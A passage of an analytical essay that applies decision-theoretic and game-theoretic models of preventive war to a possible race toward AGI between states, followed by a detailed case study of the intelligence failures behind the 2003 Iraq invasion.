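Bad evidence can be worse than none. If the agencies' warnings were no better than a coin toss and the leader followed them anyway, the average loss would be 31, more than the loss from never attacking.

### A one percent chance

At p = 0.01, with the attack's cost and chance of success unchanged, the formula favors attacking only if L exceeds 2,500, or 125 times that cost. The one-percent doctrine treats the disaster as certain, so a leader who followed it would attack whenever L exceeded 25. With a loss of 100, as in the example, attacking would lead to an average loss of 20.2, compared with 1 for waiting.

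The option of waiting raises the requirement further. If the leader could wait for proof and still have a 60 percent chance of success, an immediate attack would make sense only if L exceeded 9,900. Fallible agencies would not provide that proof, because false alarms far outnumber real ones when threats are rare. If agencies detected 80 percent of dangerous programmes and wrongly accused 10 percent of harmless ones, about 93 percent of their alarms would be false.

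The doctrine is not absurd in every case, since a state might well value its independence at more than 125 times the cost of an air raid. A lower-cost attack can also be justified by a much smaller loss. At p = 0.01, a covert operation that cost 0.5 instead of 20, with the same chance of success, would be worthwhile if the loss exceeded 62.5. The formula thus supports the distinction between sabotage and war, provided that the cost of sabotage stays low.

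An attack on a nuclear-armed rival might not be worthwhile. Suppose it carries a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. It would prevent a catastrophe in 0.8 percent of cases and cause one in 1 percent, so waiting would always be better. Increasing L, the loss from a catastrophe, would not change this, because it raises the expected harm of attacking faster than the expected benefit.

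Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a grave danger without waiting for proof. Precautions have dangers of their own, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids the precautions too and gives no guidance.

Precaution can also shift the burden of proof. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener write that the American security strategy of September 2002 called for attacking potential enemies before any threat was imminent, even when their capacities and intentions were uncertain. They write that this put the burden of proof on "rogue" states. In the formula, that amounts to starting with a high p and lowering it only when the suspected state provides evidence. A country may find it hard to prove that it has no weapon, and would find it harder to prove that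 it has no secret AGI project.

### Losses beyond comparison

Some people reply that no ordinary cost is comparable with human extinction or permanent subjugation. Tan cites economists, among them Martin Weitzman, who favour aggressive precaution against catastrophes of deeply uncertain size because the usual calculation of average losses no longer works. If L has no limit, C no longer matters. Waiting then has no value, because all it saves is the cost of needless attacks. In the original example, the chance of disaster is 6 percent after an immediate attack and 12 percent if the leader waits for proof, so someone who cares only about avoiding the disaster would attack now.

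That conclusion holds only if the attack is unlikely to cause an equal disaster. In the 30 percent case, waiting is safer once the attack's own risk of catastrophe exceeds about 9 percent. In the 1 percent case, the threshold is about 0.2 percent. So the people most frightened of catastrophe have a strong reason to wait when the original threat is improbable and the rival has nuclear weapons.

Someone who favors attacking can still argue that the two disasters are not equally bad. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, whereas a state with superintelligence might rule forever. If the leader thinks nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as permanent rule, the attack with a 1 percent risk of causing such a war is worthwhile when L exceeds about 2,900. The dispute is then about how much worse one disaster is than the other, and better intelligence about the rival's laboratories would not settle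 it.

Another problem with assuming an unlimited loss is that a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify the same response as a 1 percent chance. Any rumour would then justify an attack, as long as the attack carried no comparable risk. Tan uses the same idea for the opposite purpose. He argues that delaying AGI sacrifices only benefits that people could recover later, while deploying it too soon could do unlimited harm.

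### When chance decides how power shifts

The calculation so far leaves out the rival's reactions. In reality, the two states bargain while both watch for a change in their relative power, and each responds to what the other might do.

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) add uncertainty to Fearon's model of bargaining. Two states repeatedly divide something valuable, and either can start a war that ends the bargaining. In each round, chance determines whether a state gets a new weapon that makes it stronger. Neither state can control this process or buy enough ordinary arms to offset it. Bas and Coe assume that the weapon is worth more than it costs and that neither state can monitor the other well enough to enforce an agreement to do without it.

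Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. It can break out before either side has the weapon, especially if one side is much more likely than the other to get it, or if both expect a war once one of them has it. Because states act on expectations, they may attack to stop a shift that would never have happened, or stay at peace and then suffer a large one.

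Bas and Coe give the Soviet bomb as an example of the second mistake. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, which tested a bomb three years later. They find some evidence that American leaders held back partly because those leaders expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than it did.

In the earlier example of Fearon's model, the declining state chose to fight. If the shift in power were only a possibility, and both states would learn next year whether it was coming, the declining state would keep the peace only if the chance of the shift were below about 9 percent. The threshold is so low because the losses from war in that example equal only a tenth of the prize and war settles the dispute for ever, whereas a raid on data centres would settle much less.

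*Peaceful Uncertainty* also supports the view that doubt reduces the danger of war. In its model, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but models that assume states know these shifts in advance predict too many wars.

### When the rival can build in secret

In *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014), the rival decides whether to invest in becoming stronger. If its adversary can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from making it, and peace follows. If the investment is hidden, the rival may be tempted to complete it in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

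In a simplified version with the original numbers, the rival chooses whether to build and the leader can't see that choice. If the leader never attacked, the rival would build every time, and if the rival built every time, the leader would always attack. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The rival builds just often enough that the leader does equally well whether or not it attacks, which happens when p = C/(s × L), or 25 percent. Three quarters of the attacks then hit a rival that isn't building.

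If the possible loss doubles, the rival builds only 12.5 percent of the time, because the leader is more willing to attack. The greater danger makes the rival more cautious, but it also means a larger share of attacks are mistaken.

This reasoning assumes the rival would give up its programme to avoid an attack. Companies also build advanced AI to make money, so a government might want them to carry on even under threat. A nuclear-armed country might not believe the threat. The peaceful result in Debs and Monteiro's model therefore applies less clearly to AI than to a small state's bomb programme, even if observers could see everything the rival was building.

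Inspections could reassure the leader, but the rival may refuse them. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models this problem with a nation that wants a bomb and an enemy with imperfect intelligence, which can demand access to the nation's facilities or make a limited strike. Only the nation that wants the bomb knows how much inspections would harm it. The enemy is more inclined to attack when its intelligence is less accurate.

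Suppose the leader puts the chance that a refusing rival has a bomb at 60 percent, and the intelligence service then reports that there is none. If the service is right 70 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 39 percent, and an attack with the original expected losses and chance of success looks worthwhile. If the service is right 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 7 percent, and the leader should hold back.

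Jelnov and colleagues show that an enemy can attack a rival that refuses inspections, even when the rival has built no bomb and the intelligence service has correctly reported this. Their later paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), models a rival that may even want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. An inspection could expose an AI company's valuable commercial secrets, so a refusal would be weak evidence that the company had a dangerous system.

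### How suspicion grows while a leader waits

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model the timing of an attack on a weapons programme that has an early and a late stage. The observing state occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. It attacks at once if it learns that the programme is in the late stage, and its suspicion resets to zero if it learns that the programme is still in the early stage.

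An observer's suspicion grows between reports. Suppose that each year an early programme has a 20 percent chance of reaching the late stage, and a late programme has a 10 percent chance of producing a bomb. After one year without news, the observer should think there is an 18 percent chance that the programme is in the late stage, rising to 43 percent after three years and 65 percent after six. At some point the observer may prefer attacking to waiting another year, although it has learned nothing new. Bas and Coe conclude that this process can produce both surprise bombs and mistaken preventive wars.

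If the chances are reversed, so that programmes reach the late stage slowly but then finish quickly, suspicion levels off at 44 percent instead of rising towards certainty. This is because the continuing absence of a bomb is a sign that the programme has not got far. The result assumes that everyone knows as soon as the rival has succeeded. A laboratory could keep AGI secret for a while, so silence would reassure an observer much less.

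Bas and Coe warn that delaying a nuclear programme or monitoring it better may encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that an observer with good information can wait longer before attacking, which gives the rival more time to work. Their result qualifies the more hopeful findings about accurate intelligence, because better information can reduce the chance of an attack while increasing the chance that the rival gets the weapon.

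The observer can also offer a deal. In separate work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, whereas an early deal relies on sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse the early one.

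Hedging can also produce evidence about a rival's aims. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, neither state is sure whether their interests conflict. If the declining state adopts limited containment, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to cooperate. Cooperation is then better evidence of the rising state's real aims, enough to dissuade the declining state from war even when the shift in power is large.

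### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan's model of the AGI race, first circulated in December 2025, challenges the idea that a large enough danger makes states cautious. It is about deploying AGI, not attacking a rival. Two states compete, and whichever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces value V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise both states suffer ruin, at a cost of D each. Their average payoffs are:

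- for the state that deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state, SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to go first when that gives it the larger payoff. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out. The race to deploy therefore begins once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the ruin would be. But deployment is worth its risks to the first state only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region".

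Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, deploying it lowers a state's payoff by 10, ruin lowers it by 100, and the state that deploys second gets nothing. The states rush to deploy once V passes 20, though deployment is not worth the risk until V reaches 120. If ruin lowers the payoff by 1,000 instead, deployment is not worth the risk until V reaches 1,020, but the states still rush once V passes 20.

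Tan expects S to be close to zero because he thinks the first state with AGI would dominate its rival militarily, politically and economically. This assumption makes the rush start early. If the second state could expect 40 percent of the value, the rush would begin at 100 instead of 20. The suicide region would disappear at a share of about 45 percent, and with an equal split neither state would gain by going first. The doubts that Weisiger and Fearon raise about AGI's military value in effect give reasons to expect a higher S. They would weaken Tan's result, but it would disappear only if the second state could expect nearly half the value.

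D cancels regardless of S because both states suffer the ruin equally, and because a state that holds back gains no safety when its rival immediately deploys an equally risky system. If both held back, they would have more time for safety research, which in Tan's model makes AGI safer. But he compares going first with going second at a given moment and leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research. His conclusion that waiting has almost no value therefore comes largely from assuming that the rival will not wait.

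*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows both countries to slow down. Each chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme, and acceleration makes the AGI more dangerous. Once the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. Tan replies that this model describes a choice made before the race starts, while his describes countries already racing.

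Tan's result also does not carry over to a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival. In the nuclear standoff he uses for comparison, a state that does not strike survives, so the harm from nuclear war counts only against striking, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same numbers as before, the prize would have to exceed 120 to justify a first strike. So a government could deploy AGI recklessly but be too afraid of retaliation to bomb its rival's laboratories.

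But a state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This reason grows with the size of the possible ruin. If the state puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 50 percent and its rival's at 45 percent, the value at which it deploys falls from 20 to 10. The same belief could justify sabotage, since holding back would leave the developer it considers more dangerous in control.

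Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, directly models sabotage between the United States and China. In a single round, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds that growing risks to both countries could create conditions for cooperation, while Tan expects the opposite.

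Tan expects reliable monitoring to help while AGI is distant. A state that can verify that its rival is years away can ignore the race and spend the time on safety. When AGI is close, the same monitoring could set off a rush, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first.

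## Iraq, 2002 to 2003: war on uncertain intelligence

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their main public reason was that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, which officials together called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no significant stockpiles and no nuclear programme. Cheney's one-percent remark was about a different threat, although critics often blame the war on the doctrine named after it.

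### A remark about al-Qaeda

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. He added that the issue was not "finding a preponderance of evidence". The journalist Ron Suskind made the remark public in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same title.

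Tenet, in *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), remembers the exchange differently. In his account, President Bush was also in the room, and Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda already had a nuclear weapon. A CIA analyst said that by the usual standards it probably did not, but that he could not promise this. Cheney then said that if there was a one percent chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true". Tenet is convinced that Cheney did not mean officials should ignore contrary evidence or apply the rule to every threat. Tenet criticises Cheney on other matters, which gives this defence some weight.

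"Pursuing" a report may only mean investigating it, and the Americans began by doing that. Tenet flew to Pakistan and pressed President Musharraf to question the scientists properly. One of them eventually handed over a rough drawing of a bomb that he had shared with al-Qaeda's leaders. This response took only a flight and some diplomatic pressure, so ordinary expected-value reasoning would justify it even if the chance of a nuclear attack were 1 percent. An invasion is a far larger undertaking, and justifying one requires a much higher probability.

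WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006) summarises Suskind's argument that Cheney's doctrine guided the policies that led to the Iraq war. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind says the doctrine "separates analysis from action" and allows the United States to use its power on mere suspicion. Officials talked about Iraq in similar terms. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told NATO ministers in June 2002 that absolute proof could not be a precondition for action. This is evidence of a shared attitude, but it does not show that anyone applied the doctrine when deciding to invade.

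Washington Monthly's 2006 review of *The One Percent Doctrine* points out that the administration did not treat every one-percent threat as a certainty. Pakistan had nuclear weapons as well as the scientists who met bin Laden, yet the United States worked with its government. The doctrine would have justified attacking several countries, so it cannot explain why Bush chose Iraq. The one-percent figure also fits Iraq badly, because American intelligence agencies were telling Bush that an Iraqi bomb was likely.

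### The October 2002 Estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate sets out the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. Senators requested one on Iraq in September 2002, when Washington was already debating military action, according to the chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* in the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry. The agencies had never before produced an Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Estimate's timing suggests that it did more to support the policy than to start it.

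In the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), US intelligence agencies assessed that Iraq had no nuclear weapon and too little material to make one. Most thought it had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme around December 1998, when United Nations inspectors left, and would probably have a bomb before the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. The agencies judged that Iraq could build a weapon within several months to a year if it bought enough highly enriched uranium or other fissile material abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. They considered a bomb between 2005 and 2007 much less likely, since Iraq would have to obtain suitable equipment in 2002 and already have everything else it needed.

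US intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had high confidence that it possessed chemical and biological weapons. They were equally confident that they were failing to detect parts of its weapons programmes, so a lack of evidence did little to reassure them.

The agencies had low confidence in their judgement about whether Saddam, in desperation, would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda, a danger close to the one that had alarmed Cheney in 2001. They thought Iraq was for the moment avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because exposure would give Washington a stronger cause for war. But they thought it would probably attempt such attacks if Saddam feared an imminent assault that threatened his regime. An invasion could therefore provoke the kind of attack it was meant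 to prevent, and anyone reasoning consistently from the worst case would have had to count that risk against going to war.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented. It believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them, but it found no compelling case that he had restarted a full programme. It refused to estimate when Iraq would complete work that INR did "not now see happening". INR objected to the quality of the evidence but did not claim to know that Iraq had no programme.

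### How suspicion grew without evidence

President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why the agencies had been wrong. The *Case Study* on Iraq in its 2005 report traces the mistake to an earlier failure. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected, and they were determined not to miss an Iraqi programme again.

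In 1997 American nuclear analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted work, but could not tell whether that period had already begun. After inspectors left in 1998, Iraq had more opportunity to work in secret, but there was still no proof that it was doing so. At the end of 2000 the agencies still had no sign of major steps towards a new programme. In Bas and Coe's model of a two-stage weapons programme, an observer's suspicion can similarly rise even when no news arrives.

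AGI forecasts have a similar problem. An analyst may be able to estimate how long a laboratory would need to build AGI after a particular breakthrough, but have no way to know whether the breakthrough has happened.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts soon disagreed about their purpose. The CIA thought Iraq planned to use them as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the type of uranium a bomb needs. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for the bodies of 81-millimetre rockets.

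The Army's experts on conventional weapons supported the CIA because they thought the tubes would make poor rockets. The WMD Commission considered this the worst technical error in the dispute. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had circulated the measurements in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts said they had never received them.

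The CIA also missed a chance to check whether the tubes were for rockets. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian model, the Medusa, and one CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications. The agency turned the idea down in early September 2002 because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Energy Department's laboratory at Oak Ridge found that the tubes could enrich uranium, though inefficiently. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The department noted that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever operated so many centrifuges. Analysts who thought the tubes were for centrifuges cited their high price, up to $17.50 each, as a sign that they were important, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a similar tube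 made to looser specifications.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. CIA analysts called this a cover story, and treated evidence against their theory as evidence for it. They told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the purpose of the tubes but all agreed that centrifuges *could* use them. That agreement led many CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts to think they had found proof of a new programme.

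Most agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they disagreed over the evidence. The Energy Department, which had the experts on centrifuges, rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on other signs, including purchases of magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Most other agencies put little weight on the uranium reports and relied mainly on the tubes. INR thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets and called the African claims "highly dubious".

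Intelligence about AI would be even more open to this mistake. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot, a military planning system or an early AGI, so analysts could easily agree that a rival's new data centre was suitable for AGI without knowing what it was for.

### Public claims

Leaders sounded certain before the Estimate existed. In August 2002 Cheney told a veterans' convention that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. In September Rice told CNN that the aluminium tubes were only really suited to nuclear weapons programmes, although the Energy Department had argued otherwise for a year.

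Bush and Rice admitted some doubt about when Iraq could get a nuclear weapon, but they presented it as a reason to act and said little about the doubt over whether a programme existed. In the same interview, Rice said that there would always be some uncertainty about how quickly Saddam could acquire nuclear weapons, but "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October, Bush said that nobody knew exactly how close Iraq was to a bomb and that this was the problem. He claimed to have "clear evidence of peril" and said that the country could not wait for "the final proof". Michigan Public (2007) replayed those words during an interview with Tenet.

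Bush's choice of date also made the danger sound closer. He said Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it obtained a piece of highly enriched uranium slightly larger than a softball. The agencies agreed, but Bush did not mention their main forecast, which was that Iraq would have a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if it had to make its own material. In March 2003 Cheney went further and said Saddam had "reconstituted nuclear weapons", which contradicted the Estimate. He later said he had misspoken.

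The government also published a version of the intelligence, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified Estimate opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, whereas the public paper states as fact that "Iraq has continued" them. In its chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the Senate committee found the key judgements of the two documents almost identical, but the wording mattered to readers who had no access to the evidence. The public paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not contain INR's full dissent. The White House released excerpts from the classified version only in July 2003, and an appendix published by the Australian Parliament marks what the public paper had left out.

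### What investigators found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group issued its main report in 2004, and the WMD Commission compared the group's findings with the Estimate in 2005.

| Subject | Estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding it | Ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it declined |
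| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies: for centrifuges | Best explained by 81-millimetre rockets |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons | No substantial stockpiles or credible signs of new production |
| Biological weapons | Active programme with mobile factories | No stockpiles or mobile factories |
| Missiles | Ranges above the UN limit | Ranges above the UN limit |

The Iraq Survey Group saw signs that Saddam was still interested in having a nuclear programme once sanctions ended. But former Iraqi officials told the group that Iraq could not have restarted one in the conditions of 2002, even if he had ordered it. INR was therefore much closer to the truth than the other agencies, though it too had overestimated Iraq's nuclear effort at the time.

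The commission accepted that analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq, but blamed them for letting a reasonable hypothesis harden "into a presumption", so that they demanded evidence that Iraq had no weapons. Stern and Wiener criticised the American security strategy of September 2002 for placing this burden of proof on suspected states. Analysts had adopted the same standard in their own work, perhaps without noticing.

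### Why Saddam kept the doubt alive

Iraq had lied about its weapons for years. It hid the full extent of its old nuclear programme until 1995, when Hussein Kamil, who had directed the concealment, defected and many documents came to light. The Iraq Survey Group found Iraq more cooperative after that. But Saddam obstructed inspectors again in 1998, and by then few foreign governments believed him. Only a handful of Saddam's close advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks, so the WMD Commission thought doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of them.

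One explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to stay unsure. Buck (2025), who disclaims expertise on Iraq, suggests in the forum post *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* that Saddam used ambiguity to deter his neighbours and gained politically by resisting inspections as violations of sovereignty. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Bluffing to deter Iran made it hard to reassure the United States.

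The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer questions this account in her 2020 article *Cheater's Dilemma*. She studied Iraqi records and found that the regime struggled over how much of its past cheating to reveal. Each admission could bring punishment and new suspicion, and officials had reasons to hide embarrassing facts from both their superiors and inspectors. If she is right, much of Iraq's seemingly strategic behavior resulted from fear and disorder.

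Either explanation would make refusing inspections poor evidence of a weapon. In Jelnov and colleagues' models, a state may also refuse access and be attacked even though it has built nothing. A government with a disappointing AI programme could likewise refuse inspections to make rivals fear it or to hide earlier thefts of foreign technology.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), argues that Saddam's behaviour persuaded analysts more than any single piece of evidence did. He had put up with years of sanctions and risked an invasion, which was hard to explain if he had nothing to hide. Analysts therefore assumed he was hiding weapons and interpreted ambiguous reports accordingly. Jervis criticises them for failing to consider other motives or to notice how much of their confidence came from the plausibility of that assumption. But he thinks better analysts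 would still have considered hidden weapons the most likely explanation, though with much less certainty.

### How September 11 changed the cost of waiting

The September 11 attacks changed what American leaders thought could happen if Saddam had rebuilt his weapons programmes, though they provided no evidence that he had. Tenet describes unconfirmed reports that terrorists had smuggled a small nuclear device into the United States and planned to take it to New York, where the Department of Energy quietly sent radiation detectors. Buck writes that Cheney was also worried by exercises in which a smallpox attack killed millions. The Estimate gave even odds that Iraq's biological programme included smallpox.

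Officials applied this fear to Iraq because of what Saddam might do later. According to the notes to "Risks of Action and Inaction", a chapter of senior Pentagon official Douglas Feith's memoir *War and Decision*, the administration did not accuse Iraq of sponsoring the attacks. Tenet and Cheney instead pointed to past contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda as a sign that the two might cooperate in future. Before 2001, a leader could rely on the threat of retaliation to deter Saddam. That threat seemed less reliable if he could secretly give a weapon to terrorists who did not fear death.

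In Fox News' *Rice Suggests Former CIA Director's 'Slam Dunk' Comment Was Clear Idea*, Rice later redefined an imminent threat to fit the logic of preventive war, though she used the vocabulary of preemption. She said the question was whether the United States would be in "a stronger position" to deal with the threat today or later, not whether somebody would strike tomorrow.

The evidence that the window was closing was weak. Iraq's illicit income had grown from $580 million in 1998 to about $3 billion a year, and support for sanctions had been declining. But the agencies' main forecast still put an Iraqi-made bomb at least four years away. The United States had created a nearer deadline itself by assembling a large army in the Gulf by early 2003. It could not keep the army there indefinitely, and withdrawing it would have reduced the pressure on Saddam.

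### What the inspections could still have revealed

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. He said that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

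A few more months of inspections could probably have resolved much of the doubt about whether Iraq was building a nuclear weapon, the threat that American leaders used most often to frighten the public. A programme capable of making a bomb needs specialised equipment and usually large facilities, and inspectors could visit the suspected sites. Chemical and biological weapons were harder to check, because Iraq said it had destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping adequate records. Inspectors could test soil and interview witnesses, but small stocks might still have been hidden.

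But inspections have value only if officials are willing to change their minds. Suppose an official thought there was a 90 percent chance of a secret programme, and a 60 percent chance that a few months of inspections would detect it if it existed. If the inspectors found nothing, the official should lower the estimate to 78 percent, and to 59 percent if a second, equally thorough period also found nothing. An official who thought the inspectors had only a 10 percent chance of detecting a real programme would lower the estimate only from 90 to 89 percent after the first period.

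Cheney's view was close to the second position. In August 2002 he warned that the inspectors' return would bring "false comfort". His concern had some basis, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before, but the inspectors of 2003 had years of records and could check specific American claims. Those claims failed one after another, which should also have reduced confidence in the intelligence behind them.

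### Did leaders know how uncertain they were?

Bush and his advisers had several chances to learn about the doubts. The President's Summary of the Estimate included INR's judgement that Iraq was making "at most" a limited nuclear effort. The CIA repeatedly told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. According to Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004), Bush was so unimpressed by a CIA presentation in December 2002 that he asked whether this was the best the agency had. These episodes, together with the speeches about not waiting for proof, support the view that leaders knew the evidence was incomplete and chose war anyway.

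Tenet's reply to Bush, that the case was a "slam dunk", supports the opposite view. Tenet later wrote that he had meant only that the government could improve its public presentation. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Tenet's Mouth Is Moving*, he first questioned whether the quotation was accurate, then in 2005 admitted saying it and called it the "two dumbest words I ever said". Whatever he meant, Bush had just expressed doubt and could easily have heard the reply as reassurance.

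Much of the doubt about the intelligence never reached Bush and his advisers. The WMD Commission wrote that the president's daily briefings overstated the case through attention-grabbing headlines and repeated use of questionable data. Reports from a single source could look like independent confirmation when they arrived on different days. Most of the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological factories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Some people inside the intelligence agencies had serious doubts about him before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, although he was trying to remove weak evidence from his speech.

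Leaders' own habits removed more of the doubt about the intelligence. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) describes two ways relations between intelligence officers and policymakers break down. Policymakers may neglect intelligence, by ignoring it or selecting the parts that fit what they already think, or they may politicise it. A former official told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Tenet's memoir portrays an administration "wrapped in its own beliefs" and unable to handle information that contradicted them.

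Analysts told the WMD Commission that political pressure had never caused them to change a judgement, and the commission found no evidence that it had. But Bush had not authorised it to investigate how policymakers used intelligence. Jervis doubts that pressure was the main cause of the analysts' mistaken judgements, since intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He accepts that the approach of war gave analysts little encouragement to reconsider.

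How much doubt leaders felt seems to have depended on the claim. They seem to have been wrongly certain that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. American troops crossed into Iraq in protective suits, which suggests that their commanders believed the threat was real. Leaders knew more about the doubts over the nuclear programme, but they exaggerated the evidence in public and may have come to believe their own version. The fear that Saddam would arm terrorists most resembles the one-percent doctrine, because the agencies had little evidence about it and leaders gave it great importance anyway.

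If American leaders knowingly acted on doubtful intelligence, the Iraq war is an alarming precedent for AGI, because more honest intelligence might not restrain a government that feared a catastrophic loss. Even then, Iraq's weakness limits the comparison with China or the United States. American leaders expected to defeat Iraq quickly and were confident that it had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. They might have declined to attack a nuclear power, even if they had taken the same view of a small chance of disaster.

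If leaders were falsely certain, Iraq shows how organisations can lose their doubts as information moves from technical experts to leaders, not that doubt leads to war. The obvious remedy is to bring dissenting experts before decision-makers and to make analysts state what evidence would change their minds. *The lesson Cheney didn't learn* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) recommends similar scrutiny and faults Cheney for overlooking it in his account of the Syrian reactor in 2007. For AGI, leaders would need to hear separately from experts on the rival's chips, models and military plans, since each group might assume that another had stronger evidence.

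Jervis doubts that more careful intelligence would have prevented the invasion. If analysts had written in the Estimate that Iraq probably had the weapons but that the evidence was thin, it would still have supported leaders who wanted to act. Those leaders might have found it harder to persuade Congress and other governments.

### Explanations in which weapons came second

Tenet doubts that WMD were the principal cause of the war and calls them "the public face that was put on it", in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Tenet's Treachery*. The timing gives his view some support. On the afternoon of September 11, Rumsfeld was already considering whether to strike Saddam as well as bin Laden, according to notes quoted in Frontline's *Dark Side*. Tenet recalls "no mention of WMD" when Bush's advisers discussed Iraq a few days later, according to a review of his memoir in The New York Review of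 Books. The advisers decided then to leave Iraq out of the immediate response.

One explanation is that Washington wanted to make an example of Saddam, though others emphasise oil. Nathan (2008), in *The Retreat from Westphalia*, quotes a passage from Suskind's book saying that the main impetus was to create a "demonstration model" for anyone tempted to acquire destructive weapons or defy the United States. On this account, how many weapons Saddam had mattered less than whether his fall would frighten other governments. *What Was It All About After All?* discusses this motive alongside WMD and the hope that a democratic Iraq would inspire its neighbours. It also warns against dismissing the weapons as a smokescreen, because officials made a real argument that Saddam was too irrational to deter.

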